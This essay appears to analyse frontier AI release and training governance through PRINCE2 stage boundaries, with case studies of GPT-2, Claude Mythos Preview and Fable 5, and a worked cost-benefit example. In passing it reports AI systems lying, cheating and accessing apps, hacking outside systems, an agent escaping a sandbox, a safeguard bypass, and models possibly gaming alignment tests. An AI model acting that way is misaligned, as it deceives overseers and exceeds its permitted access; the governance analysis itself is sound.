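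A review can save more money during training than at release. Suppose a model costs £100 million to train, in two equal parts, and another £5 million to release. Halfway through training, the company cuts its forecast of what the model will earn, after running costs, to £40 million. Finishing and releasing the model would cost £55 million, so the company should stop. If it instead cuts the forecast to £40 million after training, it has only £5 million left to spend, and releasing the model would still bring in £35 million more than that. By the time a company is choosing who may use a model, it has usually spent most of the money, so the main reason left for stopping is the harm the model might do.

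### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that the company at first published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate people in emails and mass-produce abuse. It published the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the largest, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

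OpenAI spent those nine months studying models it had already built. It gave research partners access to the larger versions, so access to the full model widened from its own staff to a few outside specialists and then to everyone. In August, OpenAI planned to publish the largest version within a few months but said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change this. So, at least under its stated plan, OpenAI still had to decide whether to take the later steps.

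The evidence in November was mixed. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish, and it had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, and OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, a rate the company considered too low to rely on alone.

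Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its original plan so that the field would have a complete example of a staged release. A PRINCE2 board would have asked in August and again in the autumn whether the reason for waiting still held, since withholding a model protects fewer people once similar ones are public. In its published account, OpenAI lists findings for and against release but doesn't reconsider the schedule itself.

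### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Early signs during training suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company therefore held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use, which it had never done before. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, before anyone outside the company had access.

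They found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no threshold for cyberattack, did not require this restriction.

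Anthropic had said that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. Wider access therefore depended on safeguards, whereas OpenAI had planned GPT-2's release mainly around time. On 9 June, nine weeks later, Anthropic judged its safeguards strong enough and released Claude Fable 5. This was a new model of the same class, so the public never received Mythos Preview itself. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, and an older, weaker model answers those flagged as risky on subjects such as hacking and biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

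General access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order that led to the suspension came from outside the company's own review process. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to the model.

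### The elements compared

Published PRINCE2 guidance on AI does not cover the release of frontier models. PeopleCert's *Introduction to PRINCE2 Project Management AI Practice Guide (Version 7)* is about using AI to help run projects, and *How to effectively manage an AI project*, an article on a PRINCE2 training site, is about organisations adopting AI. The comparison in the table below is therefore new. It treats training and access separately because the developers' procedures for the two differ so much.

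| PRINCE2 element | Decisions to continue training | Decisions to widen access |
|---|---|---|
| Authority limited to one stage | Partial: OpenAI reviews frontier runs before they continue; other developers' approvals are looser | Absent: access lasts until someone withdraws it |
| Stage plan | Present: teams plan the data, computing power, containment and monitoring | Partial: a timetable or a condition for the next step |
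| Business case | Absent: the published rules deal with safety | Partial: developers describe benefits but don't set them against remaining costs |
| Risk register | Partial: periodic assessments of listed dangers | Partial: the same assessments, plus test results for the model |
| Tolerances | Partial: capability thresholds | Partial: capability thresholds |
| Exceptions | Present at OpenAI: new findings can pause a run | Partial: companies have paused access, but without a limit set in advance |
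| Board membership | Partial: the developer's own executives | Partial: the developer's own executives |
| Independent assurance | Partial: a dissenting report from within the team | Present: outside testers as well as staff |
| Premature close | Partial: reviewers can veto or pause a run | Partial: OpenAI cancelled a release, but its wider work continued |

A stage plan in PRINCE2 starts from the product, which AXELOS defines as something that people can describe in advance, create and test. A training team can describe its run in advance but can't describe the resulting model nearly as well. Plans for access can give exact dates without describing the model. Anthropic told subscribers that Fable 5 would be included in their plans until 22 June and cost extra from 23 June, but it chose those dates because it was unsure how much computing capacity it would have.

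The entries for the business case need qualifying, since companies surely make commercial forecasts that they don't publish. Solaiman and colleagues listed GPT-2's benefits, such as completing code and correcting grammar, and Anthropic says in its policy that it aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs for the world as a whole. That aim is broader than PRINCE2's, which counts benefits as the investing organisation sees them. But none of the four developers' published rules for training requires a new forecast of benefits and remaining costs. Similarly, a company may keep a risk register, but it publishes an assessment at a particular date.

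A PRINCE2 tolerance is an allowed deviation from a plan, while a capability threshold is a fixed level of ability that a developer may fully intend its model to reach. A model can also surprise its developer without crossing a relevant threshold. Mythos Preview's abilities improved faster than Anthropic's earlier trend, but the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold for automated research, and it restricted access for a reason that its thresholds did not cover. PRINCE2's risk tolerance is the closest equivalent to a capability threshold, but it relies on adding up threats in money, and AI developers have no common unit for the risks of a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a model that escapes control.

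OpenAI dealt with something very like an exception in the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff were using, on a limited basis, for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. PRINCE2 Wiki's *Managing a stage boundary* explains that a revised stage starts when the board approves an exception plan, and OpenAI's restart looks much the same. However, a PRINCE2 manager reports an exception on a forecast, before the limit is broken, whereas OpenAI acted after failures had occurred. Anthropic's 24-hour review came closer to PRINCE2 in this respect, because it responded to a prediction about the model.

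PRINCE2 is stricter about assurance than OpenAI's training guidelines, because under PRINCE2 a member of the training team could not write the dissenting report. Assurance is more independent for access decisions. Government bodies and other outsiders tested Mythos Preview for dangers including cyberattack and loss of control, and Anthropic used their results in its overall risk assessment. These testers are more independent than PRINCE2 requires, although they don't decide anything.

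### Does permission run out?

A PRINCE2 project needs a decision to enter its next stage, and so does a developer widening access to a model. If OpenAI had made no decision in November 2019, the largest GPT-2 would have stayed private. But access already granted does not expire. People could go on using the three smaller versions whatever the company decided, and Fable 5 stays available until Anthropic or a government withdraws it.

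A finished PRINCE2 product also stays in use after its project ends, but the board hands it over to an organisation that will operate it and no longer has to justify the project. An AI company that keeps a model on its own computers continues to operate it, so it has the information and the power to reconsider the release. None of the four developers' frameworks requires the developer to either renew permission for a released model by a fixed date or withdraw access. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest, since they cover all its models every few months, but a late report does not cause a model to be withdrawn.

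A leak may also cut a staged release short. Stability AI began releasing its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 by running the model on its own computers, intending to publish the parameters later. Solaiman recounts that the parameters leaked after 12 days. The company could no longer decide whether to move to the next stage, because anyone with the leaked files could already use the model as that stage would have allowed.

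### A project or a standing operation?

AXELOS defines a project as a temporary organisation that delivers products according to an agreed business case. A single model fits this definition reasonably well, but a succession of models does not, because the company plans to keep making them. For example, Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and was already preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

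Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short on safety. For the model as a product, this resembles a premature close, because OpenAI stopped after doing much of the work and with a launch in prospect. But a PRINCE2 premature close winds up the whole project. Cancelling a release doesn't settle whether staff may still use the model, whether a later model will build on it, or what happens to the copies of its parameters.

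In PRINCE2, a programme coordinates related projects to achieve a shared aim. It may last several years but, like a project, it is temporary. A portfolio is an organisation's whole investment in change, and the ordinary running of a company is "business as usual". A frontier developer's model-building is probably closest to a portfolio that has become the company's usual business. Reviewers who look at one model at a time can reject any of them without asking whether the company should keep building more capable ones. Each new model will also look like a modest addition to the last. A review of the whole series has to happen above the level of the individual model. Anthropic's chief executive and board receive a Risk Report covering all its models, so they are better placed to do this than the people approving a single release.

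### Who has a seat?

A PRINCE2 board represents three interests: business, user and supplier. At an AI company, the same executives usually represent both business and supplier, because the company pays for the model and builds it. Users have no vote in the release decision, though early access has given some of them influence over it. Anthropic's cybersecurity partners and OpenAI's research partners on GPT-2, for example, used models early and reported what they found.

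Many of the people who bear the risk aren't users. Someone could use a model to attack a hospital through a flaw in its software, even if the hospital's staff have never used that model. PRINCE2 wouldn't give the hospital a seat on the board either. It would record the possible attack as a dis-benefit and leave the board to weigh it. That may be adequate when a project mostly affects the organisation paying for it, but it is much less so when the harm could fall on strangers anywhere. Copying PRINCE2's board exactly would therefore bring in the users but leave out the people with most reason to object. Solaiman observes that the people AI affects most are rarely found in large technology companies.

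*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, choose who gets early access to a model. Testing would then be more honest, because testers would have less reason to fear that the developer would shut them out for publishing unflattering results. The developer would still decide whether to release the model.

In June 2026 the US government acted as an outsider with the power to stop a release, not as a member of any board. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company first had to work out what the objection was, whereas a PRINCE2 board that rejects a plan can tell the manager what would make it acceptable. Anthropic has since promised designated government partners earlier access to models that materially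 advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and a chance to test the safeguards before broad release. This lets the government object while the product can still be changed, though Anthropic's commitments don't give the government a vote.

### Are training decisions a closer match?

Decisions to continue training resemble a stage boundary more closely than decisions to widen access do, because they come before the work. Before a training run, the company hasn't spent most of the computing budget and the resulting model doesn't exist, so refusing permission avoids both the cost and the danger. Refusing to widen access may not affect development. While Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, it continued developing the next generation of models for general release. In the model's system card, Anthropic renamed a section formerly called "Release decision process", partly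 because the risk assessment informs decisions about whether to continue training.

The table gives this claim only moderate support. Training is the closer match to PRINCE2 on limited authority, stage plans and exceptions, but access is closer on the business case and assurance. Two of training's three advantages depend on OpenAI's September guidelines, and the other developers have less explicit procedures for approving a training run. A stage boundary would suit training best, but most developers have more elaborate procedures for release.

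Some decisions about access also involve much unfinished work. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards. A board reviewing the plan in May could have stopped that work and saved some of its cost. Stopping GPT-2's staged release would have saved little, because the larger models were already ready.

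During a training run, the software saves a checkpoint and carries on, so the work continues if senior managers say nothing, which is the reverse of the PRINCE2 rule. The resemblance holds only if the company has decided beforehand that the run must wait for approval, or if someone intervenes. OpenAI intervened this summer. eWeek described the company as keeping advanced training on pause while it established alignment benchmarks, and expected customers to wait longer for new products as a result.

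Internal deployment combines the two kinds of decision. It widens the audience to the company's own staff, who use the model to do more work, including some on building its successors. For this reason, Anthropic's 24-hour review in February was probably the nearest thing to a stage boundary in the history of Mythos Preview. It drew on evidence from the training that had just taken place, and widespread internal use had to wait for the result. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's internal systems, a much narrower question than whether the work was still worth continuing.

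## What does re-justification add to a release safety review?

In a release safety review, a developer's staff judge whether a model's risks are acceptable for a given kind of access. They can do this without knowing the model's benefits. Re-justification adds a judgement about whether the remaining benefits are worth the remaining cost and risk. A model can pass the safety review and fail re-justification, for instance because a rival has just released an equally good one.

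### A limit and a comparison

In a safety test, reviewers compare a risk with a limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI developers could do this by following the practice of older industries. A developer first sets a level of risk that it commits not to exceed, ideally expressed as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead set a maximum probability for a scenario, such as a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then works out which test scores would show that a model could push risk above the limit, and how strong the safeguards must be at each score. If the safeguards are too weak, the developer pauses development until they improve.

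Benefits play little part in a safety review. The American aviation regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, however useful the flight is. Campos and colleagues suggest using a cost-benefit analysis to justify a significant departure from other industries' norms, but a developer that stays within the risk limit does not have to show that its model is useful.

Some established safety practices require more than staying within a limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the principle of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, an organisation should reduce risks that fall between intolerable and low enough to accept wherever it reasonably can. A company may therefore have to add a cheap safeguard to a product that is already within the limit. Once it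 has added the safeguard, it can go ahead with the product even if very few people need it.

Re-justification compares two futures, one in which the company continues and one in which it stops. The company should continue only if:

*expected remaining benefit > remaining cost + expected harm*

The remaining benefit is what continuing will bring from now on. The remaining cost covers computing power, staff and safeguards, plus what the same chips and people could earn on other work. Expected harm is the sum of each harm's probability multiplied by its size, and it should include only harm that stopping would prevent. The rule is for models already within the safety limit. In this simple form, it ignores the value of waiting to learn more, which matters most when a release cannot be undone.

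The rule leaves out past spending because it is the same whether the company continues or stops. If the remaining benefit is *B*, the remaining cost *C*, the expected harm *H* and the money already spent *S*, the final balance is *B* − *C* − *H* − *S* if the company continues and −*S* if it stops. The difference is *B* − *C* − *H*, which does not depend on *S*. Past spending still matters indirectly because it paid for a partly finished model, so finishing costs only *C*.

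### A worked illustration

The figures in this example are invented. A company approves a model that will cost $800 million in total, with a forecast benefit of $1,500 million after running costs. It estimates the expected harm to people outside the company at $50 million, and its safety limit is $300 million. The balance is 1,500 − 800 − 50 = $650 million, so on that information the approval is sound.

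By the next review, the company has spent $600 million and has $200 million still to spend. A rival has released a similar model, and the forecast benefit has dropped to $400 million. Tests have also shown that the company's model is better at hacking than anyone expected, so the expected harm has risen to $250 million.

| Test | Calculation ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety review | 250 is below the limit of 300 | Pass |
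| The company's own case | 400 − 200 | +200: continue |
| The case that counts harm to outsiders | 400 − 200 − 250 | −50: stop |
| The company's own case, wrongly including past spending | 400 − 200 − 600 | −400: stop |

The last figure is the company's loss on the whole project if it finishes the model. If it stopped now, it would lose $600 million.

Here, counting past spending happens to lead to the same decision as the case that counts outsiders. If the expected harm had stayed at $50 million, the correct balance would have been 400 − 200 − 50 = +$150 million, and counting past spending would have led the company to abandon a worthwhile model. The opposite mistake, continuing because of money already spent (the sunk cost fallacy), is probably more common.

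Whether the company should continue therefore depends on whose losses count. PRINCE2 leaves the board to weigh dis-benefits, so a board that cared only about the commercial return could record the hacking risk and continue. The threat of lawsuits might not change that, because the company gains $200 million by continuing and would be better off stopping only if it expected to pay for more than 80 per cent of the $250 million of harm. A business case would do little to protect outsiders unless the company, or somebody with power over it, treated harm to them as a cost.

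A review that counts harm to outsiders should also count their gains. Users often get more out of a product than they pay for it, and if that surplus came to more than $50 million, the balance would be positive again. The surplus may be small here, since customers could use the rival's model. But attackers could use that model too, so the $250 million has to be harm that this release would add. A developer has an obvious motive to count users' gains in full and to assume that attackers would have done the same harm without the release, so someone without that motive should check both figures.

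The board can also send the plan back for revision. Suppose another $60 million of work on safeguards would halve the expected harm. The balance becomes 400 − 260 − 125 = +$15 million, which is slightly better than stopping and much better than releasing the model as it is. A safety review that the model had already passed would give nobody a reason to look for this option, unless the reviewers also applied something like ALARP.

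### What the second test could change

One gain would be that people could check the claimed benefits. A developer can announce that a model will speed up medical research or make software more secure, and the large developers' published release rules don't require it to revisit the claim. At each stage boundary in PRINCE2, the manager compares the benefits so far with the forecast. To do the same for an AI model, the developer would have to specify who should benefit, by how much and by when. For example, when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, it could have forecast how many serious flaws they would repair in two months, then used the actual number to help decide whether to widen access. A developer whose forecasts were repeatedly too high would also learn to discount the next one.

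Written evidence is easier to correct than a bare conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research, which relied partly on a survey about use of the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as negative, that the sample was too small, and that the answer options were not detailed enough. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR could find these faults because Anthropic had described its evidence and shared more in private. Forecasts of benefits would probably contain similar mistakes, which outsiders can find only if the developer writes the forecasts down.

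A second test would also detect when the benefits of a release have shrunk. Developers now review a model again mostly when they see signs of greater danger, such as new abilities, new tools or an incident. The benefit of a release can fall sharply without any of these, for example if a rival releases an equivalent model.

Benefits can fade quickly even without a rival, because developers replace their own models so often. Suppose a model released now would bring in $100 million a month until its successor arrives in four months, for a remaining benefit of $400 million. If extra safety work delays the release by two months and the successor is still on time, the benefit falls to $200 million. If the release would still cost $200 million, it is no longer worthwhile, even though the model is safer than before. The company might do better to move its staff to the successor.

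Re-justification also lets decision-makers judge the project afresh. If the paper they review lists only future costs and benefits, a manager who wants to finish the model has to show what the next $200 million will buy. The manager can't rely on the original approval, because it rested on a forecast of $1,500 million that no longer holds.

Finally, re-justification would give people a legitimate reason to stop a model that is safe enough but not worth releasing. If safety is the only accepted ground for refusal, an employee who thinks a release offers modest benefits for a modest risk can only keep quiet or exaggerate the risk. Exaggerating also harms the safety review, because colleagues may start to discount its warnings. With a second test, the employee can accept the safety finding and still argue against release.

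All these gains depend on keeping the safety limit in place, so that a large forecast benefit cannot excuse an unacceptable risk.

### What developers and regulators already do

Meta records a model's anticipated benefits at the start, which gives it the beginnings of a business case. Later, it checks only the model's abilities against its expectations, not the benefits. It decides whether to deploy based on the remaining risk and publishes its reasons separately for each type of danger. It updates the published report when a change in circumstances materially alters the risk assessment, which a rival's launch normally wouldn't do. Meta could close most of this gap with little extra work if the officers who approve a release first reviewed the list of benefits again.

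Anthropic describes benefits at the level of the whole company. The contents of its August Risk Report, as listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, include a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company. Its chief executive, Amodei, gave the main argument in a public reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei believes that the company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if it is at the frontier. Even if he is right, this is an equally good reason to release almost any model that keeps Anthropic near the frontier, so hardly any finding about a particular model could count against it. Re-justification would require the company to predict something more specific, such as that rivals would copy a certain safeguard within a year of the release.

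The European Union's code of practice has the most developed rules for reopening a safety decision. Signing it is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later. In the code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, developers who sign promise to specify how much systemic risk they will accept, meaning the large-scale risk that the most advanced models pose. They then apply that same test when deciding whether to proceed with developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.

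The limit has to include a safety margin. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the margin allows for a model that improves after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people find ways around. They find that developers often leave this margin out of their frameworks. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should add enough safeguards to make it acceptable, halt deployment, or recall the model.

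Developers who sign the code must also explain their decision in a model report for the EU's AI Office. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the report to justify the conclusion that the risks are acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. That could be further training, new tools, a change in how people use the model, a serious incident or evidence that the original tests were misleading. For its most capable models, the developer must normally also provide an update at least every six months.

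This is close to re-justification, since developers have to say in advance what would change their minds and then check whether it has happened. But they justify only the level of risk. In the worked example, the company would have to update its report because the model had become better at hacking. It could then correctly report that the risk was still within the limit, without mentioning that three-quarters of the benefit had gone.

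A safety case that developers keep up to date would serve a similar purpose. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues proposed a system for this in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). In most industries, engineers write a safety case before they put a product into use and seldom revise it, because revision is slow and expensive. The system borrows methods from self-driving cars. Developers attach measurable indicators to the claims in the argument, and software checks whether the claims still agree with the latest evidence. For example, a claim that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack might rest on a low test score. If a new version scores higher, the software flags the claim, and people revise the argument or strengthen the safeguards. The researchers used a template for a safety case about hacking to show how the system could work, but they did not show that it prevents accidents.

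Developers could track claims about benefits in the same way. For example, somebody could check every week whether it is still true that "no other model can do this work at a similar price." If that claim were in the record, the rival's launch in the worked example would immediately call the approval into question. However, the software can only track claims that people have thought to write down. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. They also doubt whether a tool designed for mature technology suits one that changes as fast as AI.

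### An approval that depends on what a model cannot do

METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report shows how an approval can expire. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. Their best guess was that the company was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples the company withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

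The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They had no obvious reason to make the company's position look weaker than it was, so their finding about what the report's conclusion depends on deserves to be taken seriously.

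If a review concludes that risk is low because a model isn't capable enough to do great harm, that conclusion doesn't carry over to a more capable model, even one with the same safeguards. Anthropic could take as much care as before and the risk would still rise. The company would then have to rely on its safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the argument the reviewers found less convincing.

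Limited ability has been a temporary reason for judging risk to be low before. In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original report alone. Evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model could not do the research in important fields. That evidence was about one model, and Anthropic soon had better ones.

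ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August the company had raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models got nearly everything right and the tests could no longer measure how much the models had improved.

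In November, 16 weeks after the date it was assessing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were both improving and becoming harder to measure. The reassuring premise is therefore becoming less likely to hold and harder to check.

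An approval of this kind should specify the ability that the model must lack, the test that would reveal it, and how often staff will run the test. In PRINCE2's terms, this would be a tolerance, so staff would have to go back to the decision-makers at once if they forecast that the model or its next version would gain the ability. A test that didn't find the ability would not fully settle the matter, because Anthropic lists as limitations of its argument that models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Such an approval would still be better than one that nobody has to revisit until the next report.

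None of this requires a forecast of benefits. A company could put expiry conditions on its safety findings without writing a business case, and the EU's code already pushes companies toward such conditions. A developer can get much of what looks attractive in PRINCE2's repeated reviews by repeating its safety review at the right moments. The business case adds the comparison with benefits, so its value depends on whether anyone can make that comparison well enough.

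### Are the estimates good enough?

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident bound on the risk even over a period of months. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no relevant history of losing control of AI from which to estimate a probability, and that a single score can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. They also find no agreed way to add up different kinds of harm.

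In the worked example, the expected harm of $250 million could represent a 1 in 4,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance is 1 in 40,000, the expected harm is $25 million and the balance is +$175 million. If it is 1 in 400, the expected harm is $2.5 billion and the balance is −$2.3 billion. No existing test can tell these probabilities apart, so a company that relied on the formula would be basing its decision on a guess.

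This is a strong argument against using the rule to approve catastrophic risks, but a weaker one for dropping the comparison, because a safety limit needs estimates too. Somebody has to estimate the $250 million that is compared with the $300 million limit, or judge that a model's help to an attacker falls short of "substantial". Campos and colleagues observe that a developer that never states how much risk it accepts still sets a level implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't see that level. Similarly, a company that releases a model has decided that the benefits are sufficient, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

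The other two quantities are easier to estimate. Companies routinely budget for the remaining cost and forecast revenue, though gains to the public are harder to value. Sometimes these two figures are enough to decide. If the forecast benefit in the example had dropped to $150 million, less than the $200 million still to spend, the company should have stopped however small the risk was.

In the remaining cases, reviewers can work out how small the risk would have to be for release to be worthwhile. If the benefit is $400 million and the cost is $200 million, it is worthwhile only if the expected harm is below $200 million. For a trillion-dollar catastrophe, that means a probability below 1 in 5,000. Nobody can measure such a probability, but reviewers can ask whether anyone will defend the claim that it is that low, and on what evidence.

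The answer they need also depends on the benefit. If the forecast had stayed at $1,500 million, the release would have been worthwhile at any probability below about 1 in 770. After the rival's launch, the company needs evidence that the probability is below a threshold 6.5 times lower, although its own model has not changed. Reviewers who look only at the safety limit would accept the same evidence in both cases.

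## Can a business case weaken a safety review?

If a release with low forecast benefits needs stronger evidence of safety, then raising the forecast reduces the evidence required. An optimistic sales forecast could help a manager get a release approved about as much as better safeguards would, and it is much cheaper to produce. Adding a business case to a safety review might therefore leave the public less protected than the review alone would.

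### Why the benefits might win

The objection has four premises:

1. The people who write the business case gain from release.
2. They can count revenue more easily than they can estimate the risk of a rare catastrophe.
3. Most of the harm would fall on outsiders.
4. Competition makes delay look costly at every stage boundary.

If these are all true, a review that weighs benefits against risks will lean towards release, and repeating the review won't correct the lean.

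The gains are large. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. These sums don't prove that money has distorted any particular decision. Anthropic warned the same investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay going public until it could make safety decisions with confidence. But Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

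People can use experience to correct a sales forecast much faster than an estimate of catastrophic risk. Suppose reviewers think it equally likely that a model has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is about 95 per cent at the higher risk and 99.5 per cent at the lower, so after five such years the reviewers should still give the higher figure a 49 per cent chance of being right. Over the same period they would have received 60 months of revenue figures. People who have watched a sales forecast come true for five years may well feel that they have learned as much about the danger as about revenue.

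The threat of paying compensation makes a company take only part of outsiders' losses into account. If a model caused $5 trillion of damage and a court took everything OpenAI was worth at that valuation, the victims would recover 28 per cent. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, but rejects the view that liability is enough without regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, because the incentives "do not line up".

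Competition is the hardest of the four to deal with, because delay often does weaken a company's position against its rivals. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, "at a real competitive cost". Such a company has to weigh a definite loss of customers this quarter against a danger that may never materialise. If competition justifies refusing a month of extra testing at one boundary, it will justify refusing it at every later one, because the rival will be just as close.

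A safety-minded company can talk itself into the same position. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards more if it leads, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which encourages others to do both, and that this is a poor trade if even the best company's standards are too low. Amodei accepts that a company in second place would still have some of this influence, so the case for staying in front depends on how much the lead adds, which nobody has measured.

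### What developers' rules say about rivals

Some safety rules already allow for the competitive argument, even without a business case. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a section on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to existing risk. When OpenAI updated the framework in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

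OpenAI set four conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The condition about overall risk depends on what counts as a meaningful increase, which OpenAI's own staff decide. The clause may also change, since OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules.

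Anthropic's rules on this subject are in the "Commitments Related to Competitors" appendix to its policy. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the policy requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models. GovAI notes that the Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, so Anthropic can announce that the whole industry's risk is too high even when its own contribution is small.

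A comparison with rivals can also be part of the threshold itself. One of Meta's tests for a "critical" model is whether it would enable a threat scenario that nobody could carry out without it. Read literally, this test could exclude a model simply because a competitor had released one just as dangerous. Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by the expected harm a model would add, which depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve developers they studied measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

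### How small additions become a large risk

A business case should measure harm by marginal risk, which is only the harm that the release would add. It is a problem when companies also use that figure to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1 per cent a year, and each of five companies allows itself to release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. The first release raises the chance to 1.2 per cent, and the second company adds its own 0.2 points to that new baseline. After all five companies have released a model, the chance has doubled to 2 per cent, though every company has kept to its rule. If each of them releases three such models in a year, the chance reaches 4 per cent. A limit of 1.5 per cent on the total would have stopped the third release.

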